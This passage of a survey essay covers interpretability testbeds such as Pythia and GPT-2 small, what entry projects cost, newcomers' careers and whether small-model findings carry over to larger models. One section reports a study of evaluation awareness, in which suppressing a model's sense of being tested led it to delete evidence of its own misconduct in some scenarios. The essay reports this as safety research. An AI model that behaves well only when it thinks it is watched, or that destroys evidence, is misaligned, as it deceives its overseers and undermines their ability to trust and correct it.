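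The similar timing may come from the training data rather than from transformers in general. Every Pythia model is trained on the same text, and Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn the most frequently useful patterns first, so models trained on other data might learn in a different order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) is some evidence against this, since it found similar phases in other model families, but it measured the probabilities that models give to words and didn't trace circuits. The four tasks are also easy enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more ways of reaching the answer, would show less consistency.

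### Sparse autoencoders outside the large laboratories

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues used Pythia as a set of small models with public weights and did not use its checkpoints. They worked at EleutherAI, the training programme MATS and two small safety organisations. Their paper used nearly the same method as Anthropic's work on a one-layer model and appeared a month earlier, in September 2023.

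They trained their autoencoders on the residual streams of the models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. A training run used 5 to 50 million activation vectors, compared with Anthropic's 8 billion, and took less than an hour on one GPU. To halve the memory needed, they used the same matrix to detect features and to rebuild the activations from them.

They couldn't read thousands of features by hand, so they automated the scoring. GPT-4 described each feature from text on which it was active, then GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activations on other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The highest-scoring feature responded mainly to the number 5, and the lowest-scoring had the vague description "actions performed by a subject or object".

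On average, the features scored much higher than single entries of the residual stream, random directions or the directions found by two standard statistical methods. This advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. Anthropic's control with shuffled weights later showed that such scores are weak evidence by themselves.

Cunningham and colleagues also found causal evidence. They ran Pythia-410M on a sentence like the one about Mary and John, and on a copy with one name changed, then moved features from the second run into the first. They needed fewer changes to reproduce the second run's predictions with the autoencoder's features than with principal components, a standard way of splitting activations into directions. In Pythia-70M, removing a feature for apostrophes mainly lowered the score of "s", which usually follows an apostrophe, as in "let's".

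The reconstructions lost a lot of information, however. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 40 equally likely next tokens instead of 25. The method also worked less well on MLPs, where many features never became active.

Anthropic's study was more thorough, but Cunningham and colleagues had already shown that the method worked in models with many layers. They had also applied it to the residual stream, as Anthropic did the following year with Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI gave Cunningham's team free credits for the models that did the scoring, so the team wasn't entirely independent of the large laboratories.

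### What Pythia leaves out

The Pythia models are base models, trained only to predict text. They had no further training in holding a conversation, refusing requests or reasoning at length before answering, so researchers can't use the released checkpoints to study how those behaviours develop. Their training data, the Pile, dates from 2020. The largest Pythia model scores only 32% on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option school science questions on which guessing would score about 25%, so it has little skill there to explain.

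A Pythia checkpoint taken 20 billion tokens into the 300-billion-token run isn't equivalent to a model whose training was planned to end at 20 billion, because the learning rate is still high. *EvoLM* (2025) compared the two cases in its own models and found that checkpoints from a 160-billion-token run consistently did worse than models that had completed a shorter run. An apparent lack of ability at an early checkpoint may therefore be partly due to the high learning rate.

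Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps is also too infrequent for some questions. Early in training, Pythia-160M does worse than chance on the Mary and John task for a period. The model card for *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* describes a new run that saved the weights every 50 steps to capture this period, and reports the low point at step 2,850. This is about 6 billion tokens into training, within the range in which Tigges and colleagues saw name movers appear. The run lasted only 10,000 steps, which would take about 70 GPU-hours at the speed of the original training.

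### Newer suites

Several developers now release checkpoints and training data for models more capable than Pythia. The most prominent is Ai2, a non-profit research institute. The largest model in its OLMo 2 family has 32 billion parameters and was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, twenty times as many as Pythia, according to Ai2's *OLMo 2* page. In November 2025, Ai2 released Olmo 3, which includes a reasoning model, and published the full 5.9-trillion-token dataset (Ai2, 2025). Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, notes that anyone with enough compute could retrain these models from scratch, but that they lag behind the best frontier models.

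None of this makes them direct replacements. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models learn to turn their internal state into predictions, lists why it passed over most of the alternatives:

| Suite | Problem for studying early training |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | No checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000 |
| TinyLlama | First checkpoint after 10 billion tokens |
| SmolLM3 | About 94 billion tokens between checkpoints |
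| LLM360 Amber | Checkpoints numbered in sequence, not by training step |

Every type of attention head that Tigges and colleagues tracked had appeared by 10 billion tokens of training. The study used Pythia as its main model family and OLMo 2 as a check, since OLMo 2 has early checkpoints. But OLMo 2 has a different architecture, tokenizer and dataset, so a difference between the two families could have many causes. The smallest Olmo 3 model has 7 billion parameters, a hundred times as many as the smallest model in the original Pythia suite.

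Researchers have mostly used the newer suites alongside Pythia rather than in place of it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used five Pythia models because the study required counts of how often words occurred in the training data. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) tested six Pythia sizes at eight checkpoints each. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which studied how models handle words with several meanings, closely analyzed Pythia-410M because that model did nearly as well on the task as the 12-billion-parameter one.

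Researchers rely less on Pythia when a question requires more capable models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) took most of its models from OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and LLM360, and left out every Pythia model below 410 million parameters because they performed too poorly. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) used Pythia and OLMo to study the first stage of training, but needed Tülu, a family of Ai2 models built on Llama, to study what happens when developers train a model to follow instructions.

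## What an entry project cost and what newcomers produced

Studying a testbed takes computer time and the researcher's own time. Training a network can take far more computer time than studying one that already exists. Biderman and colleagues used about 136,000 GPU-hours to train one Pythia model of each size, and anyone can download the trained models for free.

Few papers say what their computing cost. The Pythia team estimated a cost of $10 million for 25 random seeds, which is roughly $3 per GPU-hour if each seed meant one model of each size. That was the hourly rental price of a powerful data-centre GPU in 2023, and newcomers can often rent a slower one for less.

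The best-documented training time is for modular addition. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* repeats Nanda and colleagues' modulus 113 experiment in about 21 minutes on an L4, a modest data-centre GPU, or about three hours on an ordinary CPU. Even at $3 an hour, the GPU run costs about a dollar.

*200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2022), a list of suggested projects graded by difficulty, is the most useful source on researcher time. A beginner who had learned the basics might finish a grade A problem in a few days to two weeks. A grade B problem would take at least several weeks, and a grade C problem could fill a two- or three-month internship. Nanda called these estimates very rough guesses.

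| Testbed | Computer time | Price at $3 per GPU-hour | Example project and researcher time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy models of superposition | No published time, but the networks have at most about a twentieth as many parameters as the modular addition network | Probably under $1 | Test the effect of dropout: days to two weeks |
| Modular addition network | 21 minutes on an L4, or 3 hours on a processor (575-lab) | About $1 | Explain a network that does modular subtraction: days to two weeks |
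| Othello-GPT | About 40 minutes for each pass through 20 million games (estimate) | About $2 per pass | Reverse-engineer its algorithm: two to three months |
| One- and two-layer language models | About 9 hours for 5 billion tokens (estimate) | About $25 | Work out what activates one neuron: several weeks or more |
| GPT-2 small, already trained | Minutes per experiment in a free notebook | Nothing | Look for the name circuit in a similar model: days to two weeks |
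| Pythia, already trained | Under an hour on one GPU to train a sparse autoencoder (Cunningham and colleagues) | Under $3 | Trace four circuits through training: two months of experiments for a team |

Both estimates are scaled down from the training speed of Pythia-160M, assuming that training time grows in proportion to parameters and tokens. Very small networks use a GPU less efficiently, so training could take several times longer than estimated. Newcomers can also skip training, since trained copies of Othello-GPT and of one- and two-layer language models are public.

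Studying a released model can cost more than training one. Tigges and colleagues spent two months on eight partly used GPUs, which amounts to roughly 3,000 GPU-hours, or $9,000. Fully training Pythia-160M would take about 1,000 GPU-hours. Their project was expensive because they repeated every measurement across many checkpoints and model sizes.

Cheap training also makes it practical to check whether a result depends on chance. 575-lab trained the modulus 113 network twice with the same settings, random seed and data. The network learned four frequencies in one run and five in the other, apparently because the GPU added numbers in a slightly different order. A student can repeat that run ten times for about $10, whereas training even Pythia-160M ten times would cost about $30,000.

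For the smallest testbeds, labour costs far more than computing. MATS, a fellowship in AI safety research, offers a stipend of $6,400 a month for its winter 2027 programme. At that rate, two weeks on a modular arithmetic project cost about $3,000 in living expenses and a few dollars in GPU time.

### Software, exercises and a list of problems

People used to spend much of that time programming. To patch an activation in an ordinary implementation of GPT-2, you have to find the line of code that computes it and change the code without breaking anything else. Nanda's TransformerLens library gives the internal activations of GPT-style models standard names. In a few lines of code, a user can load GPT-2 small, save its activations on one sentence and insert some of them into a run on another sentence.

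Google's free Colab notebooks supplied the hardware. Nanda advised early on that they could comfortably handle models up to the size of GPT-2 medium, and that simple experiments on small models should take minutes. The largest models worth attempting had six or seven billion parameters, because a model too big for one GPU required much more engineering.

Callum McDougall wrote exercises for ARENA, a training course for people entering AI safety. Learners write a transformer from scratch, then find induction heads and practise activation patching. They can compare their code with worked solutions. Nanda suggested that learners move on once they understood about 80% of the solutions.

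Newcomers who could run experiments still needed questions to work on, and Nanda's list of problems provided some. It came with advice on methods and links to existing code. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later described it as very useful for people entering the field, but by then many of its ideas were dated. In July 2024, Nanda stopped recommending it as a source of problems, partly because it didn't mention sparse autoencoders.

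MATS offers mentors as well as money. In Nanda's part of the programme, pairs of scholars meet him for an hour and a half each week while they write a paper. Mentors can suggest a problem, spot a weak result and tell people when to give up, all of which are hard to learn from exercises.

### Five papers and their authors

Nanda was working independently when the study of grokking in modular addition appeared at ICLR 2023, a leading machine learning conference. Nanda had no doctorate but was not a newcomer, having already co-written *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* at Anthropic, and went on to lead Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Tom Lieberum, who co-wrote the grokking study, had been a master's student when he tested GPT-2 for induction heads. By 2023, he was at Google DeepMind and was first author of the Chinchilla study.

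Bilal Chughtai is a clearer example of someone entering the field. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda wrote their paper on group operations through MATS's summer 2022 programme, and it appeared the following year at ICML, another leading conference. MATS counts 144 citations of it. Chughtai later co-wrote the critique of circuit faithfulness scores and was second author of the field review by Sharkey and colleagues, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025.

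The study of Mary and John came from Redwood Research and also appeared at ICLR 2023. Alexandre Variengien, its second author, also helped find the greater-than circuit in 2023. Arthur Conmy, another author, automated the search for circuits and worked with Nanda through MATS. By August 2025 he was leading Google DeepMind's applied interpretability team.

Kenneth Li was a doctoral student at Harvard when the Othello-GPT paper appeared at the same conference. Li then used similar edits to activations to make language models answer more truthfully. Hoagy Cunningham, first author of the ICLR 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders in Pythia, was connected with EleutherAI and MATS at the time and later joined Anthropic.

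These careers show that work on small models could lead to senior positions, sometimes within a year or two. But all five lead authors had more than cheap computing to draw on. Nanda had experience at a large laboratory, Wang's team had an employer, Li had academic supervisors, and Chughtai and Cunningham had a mentoring programme.

Maintaining software was another way into the field. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Joseph Bloom, another of Nanda's MATS scholars, used to maintain TransformerLens and wrote SAELens, a library for sparse autoencoders. Bloom now heads model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute.

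### How often did newcomers finish?

Famous papers are a biased sample, because people whose first project failed rarely wrote about it. MATS's own figures also reflect selection. The programme reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and that its fellows have produced more than 215 publications in four years. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS (2026) applications, about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. People chosen this selectively might have done well without the programme.

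Selection is also quite noisy. In earlier rounds, information from the applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A timed coding test predicted who got in but not who did well. Many rejected applicants may therefore have been about as capable as those admitted, but there is no comparable record of what they did afterwards.

A public record of attempts exists for Nanda's list of problems. Jay Bailey turned it into the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, where people could sign up for a problem and link to finished work. By September 2025, 20 of the first 98 problems had such a link:

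| Type of problem | Problems among the first 98 | With linked work |
|---|---|---|
| Small language models of one to four layers | 23 | 0 |
| Circuits in ordinary language models | 38 | 6 |
| Networks trained on algorithmic tasks | 33 | 12 |
| Superposition | 4 | 2 |

Nine of the 13 problems with a plain grade A had linked work, compared with 11 of the other 85. Short projects on artificial tasks evidently got finished most often. Another eight problems listed a volunteer but no result.

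These figures are only a rough guide to productivity. Some links lead to papers, but others lead to notebooks, code or partial answers, and established researchers may have solved some problems without using the list. The spreadsheet also omits work that nobody reported. Its entry for reverse-engineering Othello-GPT is empty, even though a team that Nanda mentored traced parts of the network in 2024.

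Nanda's own scholars finish work at a much higher rate. Over four cohorts up to 2025, they included seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and nine current or recent doctoral students in machine learning. Almost all of the scholars published a conference paper as joint first author. They had passed a demanding selection process, then worked full time with a partner and a supervisor. The spreadsheet probably better reflects what happens when someone takes up a problem alone in their spare time.

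### Starting out in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Nanda recommended that newcomers spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, he advised working in sprints of one or two weeks and dropping the project after each sprint unless it was going very well. The aim was to practise the skills with the quickest feedback first, such as running and debugging experiments. Learning to choose good research questions takes much longer, so he advised beginners to borrow one, for example by extending a published paper.

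This plan still used GPT-2 small, but only for exercises. In one, learners collect 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then subtract the average activations for the sad prompts from those for the happy ones. They add the resulting vector to the residual stream while GPT-2 small generates text, then use another language model to rate how happy the text sounds.

For research, Nanda suggested Qwen3 as a default, with Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 as reasonable alternatives when a project didn't need a reasoning model. Qwen3 comes in many sizes and can answer with or without written reasoning. The suggested first projects included some that are impossible on a network that only adds numbers, such as studying how a model refuses requests, testing whether probes for truth work on a newer model, and finding a word that someone had trained a model to conceal.

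Newcomers can now reach much larger models without owning the hardware. NDIF, the academic service behind *NNsight*, offers free access to Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models. A user writes an experiment on a laptop, and the nnsight library turns it into instructions. NDIF's computers carry these out as the model runs, then return only the activations the user asked to save. NDIF's founders wanted to narrow the gap between the models researchers study and the best ones available. *NDIF* surveyed 184 interpretability studies and found that this gap was 40% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

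Neuronpedia requires even less programming. Visitors to the website can look up features, change them to steer a model and build attribution graphs. According to its blog, *The Residual Stream*, the site's software became open source in March 2025, it announced support for Llama 3.3 70B that November, and by June 2026 visitors could explore more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. An update in January 2026 extended its circuit-tracing software to any model in the widely used Transformers library, as long as the user describes how the model's parts fit together.

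For the very largest open models, the obstacle is getting enough GPUs at once. *vLLM-Lens* (2026), a tool for reading and changing the residual stream, ran three lie-detection probes on 371 examples. This took about two minutes on two H100 GPUs with Gemma 3 27B, and four and a half minutes on 16 H100s with Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. The Kimi-K2.5 run used only about 1.2 GPU-hours, but few beginners can get access to 16 connected H100s, even for five minutes.

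MATS's budgets reflect the move to larger models. Technical fellows in the winter 2027 programme can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, two and a half times their stipend. Computing can therefore cost more than labour in their projects, whereas labour used to be the larger cost. Newcomers without a fellowship can still work with free tools.

### Coding agents

Language models have also cut the time newcomers spend writing code and reading papers. Nanda thought they were a large part of why MATS scholars had improved noticeably within about six months. The 2025 advice included paying about $20 a month for a coding assistant, with two warnings. People doing the ARENA exercises should write the code themselves, because they would otherwise learn little, and researchers should rewrite their most important experiments by hand in case the assistant had introduced a mistake.

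Developers now design tools with agents in mind. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) released the software that runs Neuronpedia's experiments and expected people to use it through their agents. It supports models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4 and includes a calculator that picks the smallest suitable GPU for a given experiment. However, the developers of vLLM-Lens found that coding agents struggled to reason about the underlying software, though they could add new measurements fairly easily.

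Easier programming also makes a routine result less impressive. Nanda lets applicants use any AI tools and judges what they produce with them. By 2025, Nanda no longer considered a project novel just for finding a new circuit, unless the circuit revealed something deeper about the model.

### A twenty-hour project

Applicants to Nanda's part of MATS spend 12 to 20 hours on a research problem and write up what they learned. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, one such project from the MATS 10.0 round, took about 20 hours over eight days. It tested whether individual neurons in Gemma-2-2B could explain the model's answers without a sparse autoencoder.

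One experiment used two prompts that differed only in a city, so that the model should name Austin after one and Sacramento after the other. The author measured how much each neuron's activation changed between the prompts, $\delta_i$, and used a gradient to estimate how strongly that neuron affected the choice between the two answers:

$$\text{score}_i = \delta_i \times \frac{\partial\,(\text{logit}_{\text{Sacramento}} - \text{logit}_{\text{Austin}})}{\partial a_i}$$

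Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation on the Austin prompt. A neuron scores highly if its activation changes a lot between the prompts and the change pushes the model towards Sacramento. The author then added $\delta_i$ to the activations of the highest-scoring neurons and checked whether the answer changed.

Changing a single neuron in layer 19 raised the probability of "Sacramento" from almost zero to 15.4%. In a test with the top 100 neurons, the target answer's logit rose by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for randomly chosen neurons. The model has 239,616 MLP neurons, too many to search by hand. The author had an AI assistant write a small visual interface for inspecting the most promising ones.

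The project went well beyond a beginner's exercise, but finding something new was still difficult. Arora and colleagues had already shown that small sets of neurons could explain a model's behaviour. The applicant therefore focused on neurons that looked polysemantic, and found that some became easier to understand when compared across similar prompts. The evidence comes from one base model and a few kinds of prompt. The applicant had also planned to label neurons automatically, but ran out of time.

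The twenty hours also don't include the author's earlier preparation. The author had already applied to MATS once and spent about 200 hours over three months on a project that grouped a model's features automatically and tested the groups with about 2,500 interventions. The idea of comparing similar prompts came from that project, but the author was new to TransformerLens and had to build the method for changing neurons from scratch.

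## Which kinds of finding carried over

A finding from a small model can carry over as a phenomenon, a mechanism or a method. The table gives one prominent example of each from every testbed. "Seen in larger models" means researchers found it in a model bigger than the testbed. "Seen in part" means the evidence is incomplete or only some of the finding held, and "untested" means there is no known direct test.

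| Testbed | General phenomenon | Specific mechanism | Research method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy models of superposition | Seen in part: features share dimensions | Untested: pentagons and other regular shapes | Seen in larger models: checking sparse autoencoders on invented features |
| Modular addition network | Seen in larger models: numbers lie on circles | Seen in part: the clock algorithm | Seen in larger models: looking for waves in how a network represents numbers |
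| Othello-GPT | Seen in part: an internal model of the situation | Untested: local rules for working out the board | Seen in larger models: finding a direction with a linear probe, then editing along it |
| One- and two-layer language models | Seen in larger models: induction heads form early in training | Seen in part: the two-head induction circuit | Seen in larger models: sparse autoencoders |
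| GPT-2 small | Seen in larger models: a few heads pick out the answer and copy it | Seen in part: the name circuit. Contradicted: its negative heads favour the wrong answer | Seen in larger models: patching |
| Pythia | Seen in part: each type of head appears at a similar time at every size | Untested outside Pythia: the name circuit keeps its algorithm while its heads change | Seen in larger models: comparing checkpoints |

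All six methods work on larger models and three of the phenomena clearly appear there, but no mechanism has carried over in full. Methods face the easiest test. Patching, for example, only has to give informative results in a new model, even if the circuit it finds is unfamiliar. The methods column is also a biased sample, because researchers stop using methods that fail. A method that works on a larger model also may not be the best one there. Sparse autoencoders, for example, performed worse than linear probes.

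The untested mechanisms may or may not exist in larger models, and even the successful tests mostly used models much smaller than frontier models. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, note that most researchers who search directly for circuits do so in models of about eight billion parameters or fewer.

### When are two circuits the same?

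To say that a mechanism carried over, you have to decide what would count as the same mechanism in a different network. In September 2025, Trott argued that interpretability had no clear account of this, and compared trained models to participants in a psychology experiment. A psychologist studies a sample of people to learn about a wider population. Someone who finds a circuit in GPT-2 has a sample of one, which might represent all transformers, all models of that size, or only models trained on similar text.

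Psychologists long relied on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries, which made it risky to generalise their results to everyone else. Public language models are also an unrepresentative sample, because developers release most of them for particular research or commercial purposes and rarely try to cover the range of possible architectures, training data and starting weights.

A circuit's location is an obvious thing to compare, but the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. You could swap heads 5 and 6 in a layer, along with their weights, and the model would produce exactly the same output. Trott therefore proposes five ways in which two circuits could correspond, and uses induction heads as an example:

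| Axis | What the circuits share | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job | Present in models of many sizes |
| Positional | They sit at a similar depth | Similar relative depth in different models |
| Developmental | They form at a similar point in training | Similar timing in different models |
| Relational | They connect to other components in the same way | They rely on a head that attends to the previous token |
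| Configurational | They occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations | None given |

Trott thinks that only the functional match is strictly necessary, but that the others make a claim of sameness more convincing. Trott also suggests looking first for mechanisms that work directly on tokens and obviously help predict the next one, since training should produce these in many models. Barez and colleagues make a coarser distinction between weak universality, where models converge on similar algorithms, and strong universality, where they also converge on similar internal representations. Barez and colleagues find better support for weak universality, because the similarity scores used to support strong universality have proved fragile.

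### The same head in 36 models

Trott tested two of the axes, timing and position, on 1-back heads, which are very simple components. A 1-back head attends from each token to the one just before it, as the earlier head in an induction circuit must. Trott scored each head by the share of its attention that went to the previous token, averaged over every token in a sentence except the first. A head that attended only to the previous token would score 1.

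The experiment used 36 Pythia models, trained from nine random seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Using a 2022 Mac laptop, Trott gave each model sentences from ten English stories at 16 checkpoints and recorded the highest score that any head reached.

Strong 1-back attention emerged very consistently at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all the models and checkpoints. The average correlation between two runs was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly.

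The position of the 1-back heads varied much more than the timing of their formation. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads formed in one layer with some seeds and in a neighbouring layer with others. Across model sizes, they tended only weakly to form in the middle layers. Someone who had studied one run could have predicted when a 1-back head would form in another run, but not in which layer.

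Larger models formed these heads slightly earlier, their scores rose faster, and their strongest heads reached higher scores. Two large models of different sizes also had more similar timing than two small ones. This is some evidence that models become more alike as they grow, but the largest model tested had only 410 million parameters, about a thirtieth of the size of the largest Pythia model, and all 36 models learned from the same collection of text. Trott identified the heads only by where they attended, without checking what they contributed to the predictions, so the experiment did not test the functional axis.

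### Using a small model's circuit to find a larger one's

Shao and colleagues tested carry-over more directly, by trying to predict which parts of a larger model matter from the parts that matter in a smaller one. They began with Llama-3 models of one and three billion parameters. The smaller has 528 attention heads and MLPs, and the larger has 700. For a given task, they scored the importance of each component in the small model and converted the scores with a matrix *W*:

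$$\hat{s}_{\text{large}} = s_{\text{small}}\,W$$

To train *W*, they ran the larger model with each component's activation set between its value on the normal prompt and its value on an altered one. The higher a component's predicted importance, the closer its activation was to the normal value. They adjusted *W* until the model reproduced its normal output while relying on as few components as possible. They then trained *W* on five tasks and used it to predict the circuit for a sixth.

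The predicted circuits averaged 0.44 on a measure of how well circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour, compared with 0.25 for a random *W*. When Shao and colleagues scrambled the small model's scores, the average fell to about 0.30, so those scores contained useful information about the larger model.

The predicted circuits beat the ones found by scoring the larger model's components directly, which averaged 0.38. But on the two arithmetic tasks, the direct scores did no better than the random baseline, so they were easy to beat there. On the task about Mary and John, the predicted circuit scored only 0.31. Results were weaker when the two models differed more in size, and much weaker for the Qwen-2.5 family. The method needs access to the larger model's activations to train *W*, and it predicts which components matter without explaining what they do.

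A small testbed usually differs from a current model in more than size. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, looked at attention design. In Pythia, every attention head computes its own keys, which determine where it attends, and its own values, which determine what it copies. In Qwen2.5, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Most deployed frontier models have a similar design. Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance and counted how many removals it took to do 80% of the possible damage:

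| Task | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Copying repeated random tokens | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Recalling facts known to the whole family | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |

The two families differ from each other far more than the two sizes within each family do. Venkatesh concludes that shared keys and values concentrate circuits in a few heads, which would make many large models easier to study than people assume.

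The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because removing one shared set disables every head that uses it, six or seven at a time in these two Qwen models. For names and facts, the critical head in both models was also in the first layer, where damage could disrupt almost any later processing. Removing a random head from a middle layer did no harm, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. The families also differ in training data and tokenizer, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The results are therefore stronger evidence that something besides size matters than that attention design is the cause.

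### Why a small-model explanation can stop being enough

Training on artificial data often favours a simple, general solution. Modular addition has one exact rule, and no sum is more common than any other, so weight decay leads the model towards a compact method that works for every pair of numbers. Training on ordinary text also favours methods that work only some of the time, such as memorising common sums or estimating the size of an answer. Each of these improves a language model's predictions a little, so the model can learn all of them together.

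Large models often use several mechanisms for one behaviour, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths for addition or Llama 2's separate heads for copying tokens and whole words. An explanation from a small model can therefore be true of a large one but cover only a small part of the behaviour. If a mechanism produces all of a behaviour in a small model and a fifth of it in a large one, a researcher who only checks whether the mechanism exists will find it in both. To find the difference, the researcher has to measure how much of the behaviour the mechanism explains, and backup mechanisms can distort that measurement.

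A more basic problem is that more than one explanation may have fitted the small model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation "identifiable", a term borrowed from statistics, if it is the only one that passes the tests researchers use.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. These methods always agree on the answer but calculate different things along the way:

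| Inputs | At least one is 1 | Both are 1 | Only the first is 1 | Only the second is 1 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network is so small that Méloux and colleagues could test every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret its neurons as logical steps that fitted the activations, or more than 45,000 in total.

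One neuron's activations can fit several interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of its two inputs are 1. If you treat any activation above 0.5 as "true", the neuron detects that at least one input is 1, but if you set the threshold at 1.5, it detects that both are.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for neurons that might carry them out. They required an intervention on those neurons to have the same effect as the matching change to the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and between them they matched the network in 159 different ways, so even this strict causal test didn't single out one explanation.

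Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. That gives some hope for language models, which have to use the same components for many tasks.

These counts probably overstate the difficulty for language models in one respect. XOR has only four basic inputs, so researchers have few chances to rule an explanation out, whereas they can test an explanation of a language model on an enormous variety of text. But a language model also has far more components to build explanations from, and nobody can list all the possible explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears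 at scale should show why.

Several explanations may work equally well for predicting or controlling a model, but the choice between them matters when judging whether a finding carried over from a small model to a large one. Researchers could describe the same computation differently in the two models and wrongly conclude that the mechanism had changed. They could also apply one familiar description to two networks that work differently.

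### Behaviour that small models don't have

Some behaviours can't be studied in small models because small models don't have them. One example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could behave worse in ordinary use.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a test with 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to act unethically. In one, the model worked for a company and could delete evidence of its own misconduct while nobody was recording its actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a misaligned action in none of the 100, compared with about 11% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. But more than 80% of the time, its output also included a remark that the situation looked like a test.

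To find out whether this recognition affected its behaviour, the researchers looked for directions in its activations that might represent it. They found some by comparing two short prompts, one about an AI undergoing a test and one about an AI talking with a user. They subtracted one set of activations from the other, then removed a multiple of the result from the model's activations at every token:

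$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{conversation}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

Suppressing any of 14 directions, four from pairs of prompts and ten from sparse autoencoder features, made the model mention testing less often. Misaligned actions rose from 0% to 8–9% with the most effective directions, though most directions gave between 0% and 5%. In the scenario about misconduct, the model normally refused to delete the files, but it deleted them when the testing direction was suppressed.

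Any strong enough disturbance might have made the model behave badly, so the researchers also suppressed ten random features. Suppressing these produced no misaligned actions. This supports the idea that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but 8–9% is not its true rate of misalignment. The directions may also have contained something related to ethics, and suppressing them may have damaged the model's reasoning. Even with them suppressed, the model behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4.

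GPT-2 small couldn't have provided this evidence because it can't follow a long scenario full of emails, use tools to act on it, or notice that the situation looks staged. Nanda points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the work became possible only once much more capable models existed. Learners can practise almost the same technique on GPT-2 small, in the beginner's exercise with happy and sad prompts, but they need a capable model to discover anything about evaluation awareness.

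The behaviour has since become more common. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it is being tested, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour appear modest so far.

### From one set of inputs to another

The effect of suppressing evaluation awareness in a frontier model also depended on the test. Misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

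In their survey, Barez and colleagues discuss generalisability across this kind of change in inputs, not from a small model to a large one. They report that steering directions taken from one set of examples often work much less well on related tasks. For example, a direction that reduces toxic language on a standard test might fail on new slang or in another language, and nothing in the model would show that the intervention had stopped working.

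On scalability, Barez and colleagues describe a trade-off between compute and detail, and they see little progress on it. Probes need little compute and are fairly robust but give only a coarse picture. Circuit discovery gives a finer picture but can take more compute than is practical for a frontier model. Training cross-layer transcoders for a model with nine billion parameters can already take thousands of GPU-hours.

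Newer architectures add a difficulty that none of the six testbeds has. In a mixture-of-experts model, patching an activation in an early layer may change which blocks of neurons, called experts, process the token in later layers. The output then reflects both the patched information and the change of experts, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Some models have 256 or more experts in a layer, so researchers also have far more possible paths to search for a circuit.

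## Whether cheap entry drew effort towards unrepresentative systems

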